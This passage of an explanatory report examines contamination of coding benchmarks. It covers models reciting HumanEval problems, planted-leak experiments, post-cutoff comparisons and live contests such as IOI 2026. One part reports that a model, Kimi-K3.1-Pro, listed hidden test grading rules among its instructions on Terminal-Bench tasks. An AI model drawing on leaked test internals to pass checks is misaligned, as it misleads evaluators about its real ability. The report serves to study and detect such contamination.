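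### Leaked problems and similar problems

Training on contest problems in general is legitimate, since human contestants prepare the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call using knowledge about an evaluation during training "training on the test task" and separate it from training on test data. They don't regard it as malpractice, but they show that it can distort comparisons by making one family of models look better only because it has trained more on that kind of task. Reasoning models have usually been trained far more on contest problems than the standard models in the earlier comparisons.

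The two are hard to tell apart for contest problems, because many share an underlying task. A page that retells "Backspace" as a story about a faulty typewriter would have almost no text in common with the original but would still reveal the method. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls such a page a semantic duplicate. Its team searched all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, for semantic duplicates and reports high rates of contamination.

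### Reciting the test set

A base model continues whatever text it is given. In a common test format, the prompt shows a few solved problems and then a new one, and the software cuts off the output after the answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed the cut-off and let four base models write until they reached a token limit. They then compared the extra text with the rest of the benchmark, leaving out everything in the prompt.

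For HumanEval, each prompt contained three solved problems and the question, and each model wrote four continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. A problem counted as leaked only if the model wrote out both its description and the reference solution in full, ignoring case and spacing, so a different program that passed the tests did not count.

In one run, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered problem 66 and then wrote problems 67 to 70 in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original file. A model that had only learned to write Python exercises in the same style would be very unlikely to match the wording, order and misspelling by chance.

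Exact matches are weaker evidence when the test items resemble one another. WinoGrande, a set of language puzzles, is made up of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it in training. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, and Qin and colleagues do not count this as a leak.

They also recalculated each model's score with every recited problem marked wrong, and call the result the Anti-Hack score.

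| Starting model | HumanEval problems recited | Score | Adjusted score | Success on problems not recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 100.00% | 3.66% | 100% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 98.78% | 25.76% | about 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 76.37% | 67.84% | about 75% |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 88.72% | 82.62% | about 89% |

The last column is the adjusted score divided by the share of problems that the model did not recite. Across all 20 benchmarks in the study, ERNIE had the highest average of the four models before the adjustment (85.17) and the lowest after it (68.55).

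### What the adjusted score can and cannot measure

ERNIE recited 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems and solved the other six. The adjustment counts only those six, so ERNIE's score fell from 100 to 3.66 (6/164), the highest adjusted score it could have received. A model that had memorised the same 158 problems but could also have solved them all unaided would get the same score, so the fall doesn't show that ERNIE can hardly program.

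The last column of the table supports the same conclusion for the other models. MiMo solved about 98% of the 43 problems it did not recite, the same rate as on the ones it did. The test cannot show whether MiMo can solve most of HumanEval without help or had also seen problems it did not recite. *LeakScale* (2026) argues more generally that even word-for-word recitation does not show whether a correct answer came from ability or from earlier access. Separating the two requires the same model trained without the leak.

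The adjusted score also depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval, but more tests and some different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the HumanEval+ version of both question and solution for only 6.1% of the problems, so the adjustment lowered its score there only from 84.76 to 78.66. When Qin and colleagues required a match on the question alone, the match rate was 98.8% and the adjusted score was 1.22. The adjusted score for the same model and questions can therefore be 1, 4 or 79.

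The extra tests in HumanEval+ lowered ERNIE's score by 15 points and MiMo's by 14, compared with 11 for Hy3 and 6 for DeepSeek. Larger drops would be expected if ERNIE and MiMo were recalling programs that pass only the original tests, although scores near 100% also have more room to fall.

The test also misses leaks, because a model may remember the idea of a solution, or the whole program with different variable names, without ever writing out the official version. Partial memory can still help a lot. Zhang and Stadie's *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) models leaked forecasting questions and calculates that absorbing half of the leaked information gives three-quarters of the full gain, though a pass-or-fail programming test may behave differently.

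The token limit matters too, and probably explains some of the difference between ERNIE's results on MBPP and MBPP+. On MBPP, with a limit of 256 tokens per continuation, ERNIE reproduced the text of 25.4% of the questions. On MBPP+, which reuses MBPP questions but had a limit of 1,024 tokens, it reproduced 44.7%. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no match does not mean the training data were clean.

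The results show that a starting model may not be a clean baseline. For example, ERNIE already scores 100% on HumanEval, so a researcher who trains it further cannot measure any gain on that benchmark. None of the 20 benchmarks is a contest set such as LiveCodeBench, so the results do not show that the contest scores in earlier sections are inflated.

### Familiar tasks, slightly changed

Recitation tests work on base models, but a finished reasoning model rarely continues into the next test problem. One alternative is to change a familiar task slightly and see whether the model still solves it. MaxxBench does this with 89 long software engineering tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Its developers changed a requirement or the starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase file names, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two recent models on both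 the original and modified tasks.

| Model | Original tasks, pass@1 | Changed tasks, pass@1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (Moonshot AI) | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |

Lower scores on the changed tasks could mean that the model had memorised the original solutions, or that the changes made the tasks harder. An unusual requirement is easy to overlook, and a model trained on ordinary software will tend to follow the usual conventions instead. The new tests may also contain mistakes that have been fixed in the older ones. The comparison has no control, such as a model that finished training before DeepSWE came out. If that model's score also dropped by about 14 points, memorisation would not be the cause.

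The size of the drops is also uncertain. Each model attempted each task four times on the original set and twice on the changed one. If repeated attempts at a task add no information, the unpaired 95% interval is about ±13 points for the DeepSeek model and ±12 for Kimi. A paired interval would probably be narrower, but a drop of 5 points or of 20 would still be plausible.

Qin and colleagues found more specific evidence in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of 63 tasks, the output included grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for the model's predecessor, Kimi-K3. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi-K3. On a task that asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, its list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

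Another language model decided which rules counted as hidden, and a model could guess some of them, since harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices. But guessing does not easily explain the large increase from one version to the next, or why a model would list a guess among its instructions. These are agent tasks, and the same test has not been reported for contest problems, where the equivalent sign would be a model knowing an edge case before working it out.

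### Planting test problems on purpose

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a leak is to add test problems to the training data deliberately. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions.

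Up to ten copies barely changed the share of problems solved. The score rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached its ceiling at the highest copy counts. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gain disappeared, even with 3,162 copies. The largest model solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems, the same as with no copies.

That result shows that the gain came from recall, but it is weak evidence about models that can already reason. The models tested could not do competition mathematics, so they had no existing ability for a leaked solution to improve. A capable model trained on the solution to "Backspace" might learn to read strings from the end and use that technique on other problems.

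The experiment also explains why leaked solutions are fragile. The loss on token t of a memorised solution, a measure of how unsure the model is about that token, roughly follows

L(t) = E + A × t^(−α),

where E is the uncertainty that never goes away, and A and α describe how quickly the rest fades as the model gets further into the text. The chance of reciting a whole solution is about exp(−[L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)]) for a solution of T tokens. If E is 0.01 and the rest is negligible, a 100-token solution survives 37% of the time and a 400-token one only 2%. With enough copies, E is close to zero and α exceeds 1. The sum then stops growing, and the model can recite even long solutions reliably.

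Temperature matters for the same reason. With 1,000 copies in training, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40, but settings up to about 0.56 had little effect. At least in models this small, greedy decoding and the temperature of 0.2 often used for LiveCodeBench therefore leave recall almost intact, while testing at 1.0 would suppress some of it.

The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of them. In DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, one copy would make up about 0.00001%. *The Contamination Paradox* argues that the effect of contamination depends on both the test set's share of the training tokens and the model's size, because a larger model has more capacity to memorise and a larger share gives it more to gain from memorising. This would explain why some experiments find large effects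 and others almost none.

Larger models need fewer copies of a test question to memorize it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. It inserted questions from several benchmarks into the training data, each a randomly chosen 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the same model saw some questions and not others, comparing its scores on the two groups directly measures the effect of exposure.

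In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test questions raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. In those trained on 500 billion, accuracy rose more slowly as the number of copies grew. Seeing some of a benchmark's questions mostly did not help the models answer the others, and on WinoGrande it made them slightly worse. But Wei and colleagues planted no programming problems, and most of their questions only required choosing between given answers, which takes far less memorization than reproducing a program.

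Memorisation also depended on when the model saw the planted text. A model that saw it only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end, while one that saw it only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw it throughout. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports that models can forget leaked benchmark answers as training continues, although the effect of 144 repetitions was still detectable after much more training. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved the lightly contaminated models but raised the test loss of the heavily contaminated ones, probably because they forgot what they had memorised.

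These findings make a leak in the reasoning stages more worrying than one in pre-training. Distillation comes late, uses much less text and repeats each problem many times. The 1.2 million traces that Ficek and colleagues used for their smaller model average about 55 per problem, and the model made three passes over them. A benchmark problem accidentally left in that set would appear in training more than 160 times. The traces differ in wording, so Hubble's counts of exact copies do not apply directly. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrased test questions could not answer the originals, but that one trained on paraphrased biographies could retrieve the facts in new contexts.

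### Does contamination differ by programming language?

If contest solutions leak through the web, they should help most in the languages that contestants use, chiefly C++ and Python. Ivanova and colleagues report evidence of language-specific contamination in Multi-LCB. As a check, the table uses their figures to compare Qwen3-235B-Instruct's pass@1 on the newest problems with its pass@1 on the whole set, most of which is older.

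| Language | Newest problems | All 1,055 problems | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 42.7% | 59.4% | 16.7 | 1.39 |
| Python | 43.8% | 59.8% | 16.0 | 1.37 |
| TypeScript | 19.5% | 27.0% | 7.5 | 1.38 |
| Scala | 28.1% | 35.4% | 7.3 | 1.26 |
| Kotlin | 41.1% | 46.3% | 5.2 | 1.13 |

The rise in points is largest in C++ and Python, as the leak explanation predicts, but easier problems could also produce this pattern, because a model that is weak in a language gains fewer points from them. Scores rise by a factor of 1.26 to 1.39 in all twelve languages except Kotlin. The Thinking version fits the leak explanation even less well. Its scores rise most in Ruby (15.6 points), which few contestants use, and less in Python (11.6 points).

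In an appendix, Ivanova and colleagues weaken their own claim by finding that scores fall over time similarly in every language. They conclude that the cause is probably common to all languages, either leaks or rising difficulty, and their data do not support a clear difference between languages.

### Checks that developers run

Developers usually try to remove test problems before training. Ficek and colleagues excluded every IOI 2025, ICPC 2025 and LiveCodeBench Pro problem from both training stages, then removed duplicates of those problems from the remaining data. They do not describe their matching method, which determines what duplicates they could find.

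The simplest way to find leaked problems is to search for long runs of identical words. This catches copied benchmark files but misses translations, problems retold with a different story, and solutions posted without the problem statement. Searching by meaning catches more. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The Olmo 3 screening used this method but covered only 1% of the pre-training data. Embedding search also needs a similarity threshold, and with contest problems a strict one would remove legitimate practice on standard techniques.

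Checking new training data for test problems does not show whether the starting model or the teacher model has already seen them. Ficek and colleagues could remove LiveCodeBench Pro problems from their own set, but not from the earlier training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the traces. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) has the same problem in a controlled experiment that adds test questions to the training of a small public model. Because nobody can certify that the model had never seen those questions, the paper claims to measure only the effect of the added exposure.

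Choosing a model by its test score can also inflate that score, even if no test problems enter training. To pick a teacher for their live run at IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues compared two models on IOI 2025, one trained on traces from GLM-5.2 and the other on traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With one sample per problem, the first scored 59.4% of the points and the second 50.7%, so they chose GLM-5.2. This choice favors models that do well on that particular contest, so the 59.4% is probably a little optimistic.

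*Spiking the training data to adjust for test set contamination* proposes that developers insert some test problems into the training data at known rates, to help estimate how much accidental leaks raised a model's score. The planted problems show how strongly the model reacts to exposure, which calibrates the estimate. The method gives partial credit for leaked problems instead of marking them all wrong, and the paper tests it on Hubble's matched pairs of clean and contaminated models. It requires the developer's cooperation because outsiders cannot plant problems in a finished model.

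Ficek and colleagues did not need these checks for IOI 2026, because their system solved the problems during the contest, before the organisers published them.

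## Do problems published after the training cutoff solve the contamination problem?

A problem published after a model's training cutoff gives that model a clean test, but the usual benchmarks contain few or no such problems for the newest models. The latest large LiveCodeBench set covers August 2024 to spring 2025, while several leading models of 2026 have cutoffs between August 2025 and January 2026. Researchers also estimate how much leakage raised a model's score by comparing its results on problems from before and after its cutoff. That comparison misleads unless it includes a second model to measure how much the problems themselves changed. With this correction, leakage appears to have raised the pass@1 of the standard models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about nine points on LiveCodeBench problems near their cutoffs.

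### Release dates and the first score drops

Jain and colleagues attached contest dates to LiveCodeBench problems, so a tester can score a model on problems from any period. To get an uncontaminated score, the tester uses only problems published after the model's training cutoff. If the developer has not published a cutoff, the tester uses the model's release date instead, which is safer because most training must have ended by then.

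To look for leaks, the team also plotted pass@1 on LeetCode problems in two-month windows of about 40 problems each. Several models' scores dropped sharply at about the time their training data ended. The score of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter instruct model dropped after August 2023, just before its release, and GPT-4o's dropped after its official cutoff of November 2023. The DeepSeek model's base model fell from about 60% on problems from May 2023 to about zero on those from September. Mistral's code model Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

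Jain and colleagues report that Claude 3 Sonnet's performance dropped after April 2024, but they also list it among the models with no significant change over time. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, so a drop after April fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet better, whose training cutoff is April 2024.

A drop of 60 points is hard to explain without leakage. Smaller drops are harder to interpret, because the standard error of a score on 40 problems can reach 8 points. The drops appeared mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level. LeetCode solutions may have been more common in the training data, but LeetCode's contests may also have become harder over those months while AtCoder's did not.

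In their main comparison of models, Jain and colleagues kept only problems from September 2023 onwards. This removed the problems that had probably leaked into the DeepSeek models, but left about two months of problems that GPT-4o could have seen.

### Benchmarks older than the models

Wang and colleagues tested their Nemotron-Cascade models on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, which they say covers August 2024 to May 2025, and on a LiveCodeBench Pro set from the second quarter of 2025. The table compares these windows with the training cutoffs of recent models. The DeepSeek-R1 cutoff comes from *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Zhang and Stadie.

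| Model | Cutoff | Clean part of LiveCodeBench v6 | Clean part of LiveCodeBench Pro, 2025 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | July 2024 | All | All |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | All but the first two months | All |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | About the last three months | All |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | Almost none | May and June |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | None | None |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | None | None |
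| Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax-M3 | January 2026 | None | None |

Every v6 problem had been public for about three months or more by GPT-5.4's training cutoff. Even problems from the last quarter of 2025 would be too old to test Claude Opus 4.7 or MiniMax-M3. DeepSeek-V4's scores of up to 93.5% on LiveCodeBench probably have the same weakness, because the earlier DeepSeek-V3.1 already had a cutoff of March 2025.

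The cutoffs in the table are less firm than they look, because a published cutoff usually describes the pre-training data, and reasoning models go through further training that may use newer contest problems. For example, Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3 models and published their own in December 2025, so the Qwen3 cutoff is not enough to determine whether their models were trained on a problem from May 2025. The relevant date is that of the newest problem used at any stage of training, which developers rarely publish.

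### Why a drop at the cutoff is ambiguous

Later problems may be harder. All seven models in Wang and colleagues' results scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower on version 6 of LiveCodeBench than on version 5, which starts at the same date but stops three months earlier. If version 5 has 279 problems and version 6 has 454, as other tests of these sets suggest, then the models scored about 4 to 8 points lower on the 175 added problems than on the older ones.

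One of the seven was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, whose pre-training data ended before any of these problems appeared. It scored 74.8% on version 5 and about 71% on the added problems. Leaks in pre-training cannot explain that drop, so the added problems were probably harder. But the drop is within the sampling error for one model, and the agreement among the seven models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were all tested on the same problems.

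A model also knows more about some periods than others for legitimate reasons. Training data cover recent months more densely than distant ones, and knowledge goes stale after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie demonstrate this with forecasting questions, which ask a model for the probability of an event. They tested five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff so that no model could have memorised an outcome. They then split each model's questions at the median date. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, a pattern auditors usually read as leakage. When they restricted all five models to the same short window, from March to July 2026, the differences almost vanished.

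This effect is probably weaker for contest problems than for news, because programming methods, such as reading strings from the end, do not go out of date. Changes in difficulty and in the mix of problem types probably matter more for code.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that more data of the same kind cannot separate these causes. Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems published before its cutoff. Without leakage, it might have solved anywhere from 0% to 50% of them. The observed scores can't narrow that range, because nobody can observe how the model would have done on those problems if it had never seen them. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a benchmark is clean either, since leakage could have raised the scores on older problems that were harder.

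### Subtracting the change in a control model

Their remedy is to bring in information from outside the model's own scores. The version they apply to code uses a control model in a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

1. Take the problems published within a fixed number of days of the target model's cutoff, on either side. The main analysis uses 160 days.
2. Subtract the target model's pass@1 after the cutoff from its pass@1 before it.
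3. Do the same for a control model that has no cutoff inside the window. Its score should change only because the problems changed.
4. Subtract the control's drop from the target's drop. The remainder is the estimated effect of leakage at the cutoff.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Before the target's cutoff | After it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 50% | 34% | 16 |
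| Control model | 62% | 55% | 7 |

The problems after the cutoff were harder, and the control's results suggest that the added difficulty accounts for 7 points. The other 9 points are the estimated effect of leakage.

The control's score must respond to changes in the problems in the same way as the target's, but the control can be a weaker model. It can also be contaminated if the goal is to measure a jump at the cutoff. A model whose cutoff comes after the whole window may have seen every problem in it, but its exposure should not change suddenly on the date when the target's training data end.

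A difference in ability can break that requirement, and the Elo formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the average problem rating rises from 1200 to 1300 at the cutoff. A target rated 1200 would drop from 50% to 36%, while a control rated 1700 would drop only from 95% to 91%. The method would show about 10 points of leakage when there was none. This matters because the usual controls are strong reasoning models and some of the targets are weaker standard ones. The best safeguard is to repeat the calculation at dates other than the target's cutoff. A steady rise in difficulty should produce false leakage at those dates too, while a real leak should appear only at the cutoff.

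Zhang and Stadie tested their method on leaks they had planted. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that invented news stories about real forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. At the pretend cutoff, the score of the copy trained on the outcomes jumped by 0.052 on their accuracy scale and the other's by 0.012, so the method found the leak.

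The jump was also about twice as large as the true average gain per question, which was 0.024. Most of the leaked stories reported that an event had not happened, so the first copy was biased towards "no" on every question. This lowered its accuracy after the cutoff and made the drop look larger. A jump is good evidence that a leak exists, but it measures the size of the leak only roughly.

### Results on LiveCodeBench

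The team applied the method to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to April 2025. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used published results for each problem. For the four newer models, they generated one greedy program per problem and graded it themselves.

| Model | Cutoff | Estimated leakage (share of problems) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | +0.090 | Excludes zero |
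| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | +0.095 | Excludes zero |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | +0.005 | −0.058 to +0.072 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | July 2024 | +0.051 | −0.013 to +0.115 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −0.119 | −0.185 to −0.051 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | December 2024 | −0.002 | −0.078 to +0.075 |

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o. Its estimate stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points as the team varied the window from 100 to 300 days on each side, but was statistically significant only at 160 days or more. Comparing problems of equal difficulty gave 8.9 points. At five other dates where GPT-4o had no cutoff, the estimates were all slightly negative, so a steady rise in difficulty does not explain the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate fell to 7.9 points in the equal-difficulty comparison, with an interval that just included zero. The team treats it as supporting evidence only.

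DeepSeek-R1 may be a flawed control. Zhang and Stadie count it among the models whose cutoffs come after the last problem, which dates from April 2025, but DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, and *Test of Time* gives its cutoff as October 2023. That is also GPT-4o's cutoff in this analysis. If the October 2023 date is right, R1's performance may have dropped at the same point, and subtracting that drop would make GPT-4o's leakage look too small. The effect seems minor, since the estimate was 8.6 points with R1 as the control and 9.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

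The results for GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2 do not rule out contamination. GPT-5-Mini's interval implies a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the team treats 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points, as the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect. The test could therefore have missed a contamination effect slightly smaller than GPT-4o's.

DeepSeek-V3's estimate was positive but not significant at its own cutoff, and was significant only at two earlier dates, April and May 2024. Zhang and Stadie suggest that solutions from that spring's contests may have leaked without a sharp boundary, but they do not claim to have detected a leak.

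The method fails for GPT-5. By the team's formula, a negative value means that GPT-5's score held up better after September 2024 than the controls' scores did, but they write that the controls improved more on the later problems. On either reading, GPT-5 and the controls responded differently to the same problems, so subtracting one change from the other does not isolate leakage. The team calls this a failed assumption for pairs of models from the reasoning era. The two controls, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M1, may have seen more solutions to the older problems than to the newest ones, because the newest solutions had had less time to spread. The controls' own leakage would then distort the estimate.

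The nine-point estimates apply only to problems published near the cutoff. To correct a whole benchmark score, the team would need a control model that had seen none of the problems but otherwise behaved like the target. They tried GPT-4 from June 2023, whose training data ended before the first problem was published. It gave estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points, but its scores over time did not track GPT-4o's closely enough for it to be a good control, so they give no corrected score for GPT-4o. Leakage could raise GPT-4o's score on older problems by more than nine points, since copies of a solution accumulate on the web after a contest and a crawl may miss the latest ones.

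### Rewriting the problems

Rewording the problems is another way to test for leakage. Zhang and colleagues took 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024 and had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the statements so that the original solutions still worked. The performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4 dropped clearly after their training cutoffs on the original problems, but the drop disappeared on the rewritten ones.

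This is evidence that the original drop came from leakage. If the later problems had been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewriting, because each still required the same algorithm. More likely, the models had linked solutions to the exact wording of the older problems. A model that has memorised a program for "Backspace" might produce it when given the original statement but not when given a new story with the same task.

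The experiment covered only two models, and rewriting may have changed the difficulty of some problems more than others. For instance, o4-mini might have made some later problem statements clearer.

The same team also showed that a leak doesn't always show up in scores over time. They had o4-mini write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers, and tested eight models on them. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. When the team instead blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, most models scored lower on papers published after their cutoffs, by up to about five points.

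For a direct check, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2 with public training data, and picked 40 papers known to be in those data. They used influence functions to estimate which training documents had most influenced the model on each question. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 sampled documents for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. Forty papers is a small sample, but in this case rewritten questions would fail to reveal contamination. They state that the absence of a drop does not rule out contamination.

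This limitation matters more for reasoning models because they may have learned the method of a leaked solution, as well as its text, from distilled traces. Rewriting the problem would not remove that advantage.

### Which way leakage biases the gap

Reasoning models are usually newer than the standard models they are compared with, so their training cutoffs tend to be later. The effect of leakage on the gap therefore depends on when the problems were published.

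| Problems published | Models that could have seen them | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before both cutoffs | Both | Shrinks |
| Between the two cutoffs | Only the newer model | Widens if the newer model is the reasoning one |
| After both cutoffs | Neither | None |

The gap tends to shrink on the oldest problems because a weaker model has more to gain from each leaked problem. In the previous section's example, with true scores of 60% and 30%, leaking 20% of the problems to both models cut the gap from 30 points to 24. If only the standard model had seen them, the gap would fall to 16 points.

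Ivanova and colleagues' Python scores for Qwen3-235B fit this pattern, since the gap between its Thinking and Instruct versions was about four points narrower on the whole LiveCodeBench set than on the newest problems. But any easier problems in the full set would also narrow the gap, because they leave the stronger version less room to gain.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5-Mini on problems from November 2023 to May 2024 would create the opposite bias and widen the gap, because only GPT-5-Mini could have seen those problems. The estimate for GPT-5-Mini suggests that the effect would be small, although its interval allows up to 7 points. There is no usable estimate from code for newer reasoning models, because GPT-5's result failed its own check.

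Several of the main comparisons avoid most of this problem. OpenAI tested o1 and GPT-4o on contests held after their training data ended. CodeElo's contests began in May 2024, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cutoff and probably after o1-mini's, since its successor o3-mini has a cutoff of October 2023. DeepSeek-V3 and the May 2025 version of R1, which were compared on AetherCode, both have a listed cutoff of July 2024, so neither had an advantage from pre-training, although R1's later training may have included newer problems. These comparisons still show large gaps, so leakage cannot be the main cause of the gaps.

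Running one model with thinking on and off means both modes have had the same exposure to the benchmark problems. Leakage can still shrink the pass@1 gap between them if the model can recall a solution without thinking.

### Contests that no model could have seen

A live contest removes the uncertainty about cutoffs, because its problems are not public until it begins. The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Ficek and colleagues reported a live score of 535.4 for their system there. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27.

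The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the contestants, with three problems in each and no internet. It could submit at most one program a minute. The IOI did not supervise the run.

The system used far more computation than a contestant could. With GenCorrect and a larger final round, it wrote as many as 1,800 programs per problem and 10,800 in all, using up to 760 GPUs at once. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

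To generate text 3.7 times as fast in the live run, they stored the model's weights at lower precision. This lowered its score with one program per problem on the 2025 IOI from 59.4% of the points to 52.8%, or about 317 out of 600. The live score of 535.4 therefore depends heavily on repeated sampling, selection and feedback, and is weak evidence of the model's pass@1.

The live contest offers a rough check on the team's earlier results. After the contest, the team ran their standard pipeline five more times on the same problems and averaged 521.72. The lowest run scored 495.0, which would have placed just behind Xu. An earlier version of the system had scored 502.0 on the 2025 problems. The team had removed those problems from their own training data, but they were already public when the system was trained. If leaks had greatly inflated the 2025 score, the score on the unseen 2026 problems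 would probably have been lower. The 2026 problems were also probably harder for people, since the gold threshold was 77 points lower. The comparison is loose, though, because the 2026 system used a stronger teacher.

In July 2026, an OpenAI system competed against some of the world's best competitive programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it solved all five problems in the algorithm contest within the seven hours allowed, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It also won the heuristic contest, in which programs compete to find the best solution to a problem with no known perfect answer, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive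 programming contest* (2026), the algorithm contest was an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored.

Solving five out of five problems does not give a pass@1 either, and five problems are too few to measure the gap between two models precisely.

Researchers could still use live contests to compare reasoning and standard models. The 2026 IOI problems remain clean for any model whose weights were final before 9 August 2026, so a tester can run older models on them and compute an ordinary pass@1. But collecting enough problems takes time. LiveCodeBench gathered about 50 a month for version 6, so a set of 167, the size that gave a paired interval of about ±7 points in the earlier example, would take more than three months. By then, developers might have released newer models trained on some of the problems.
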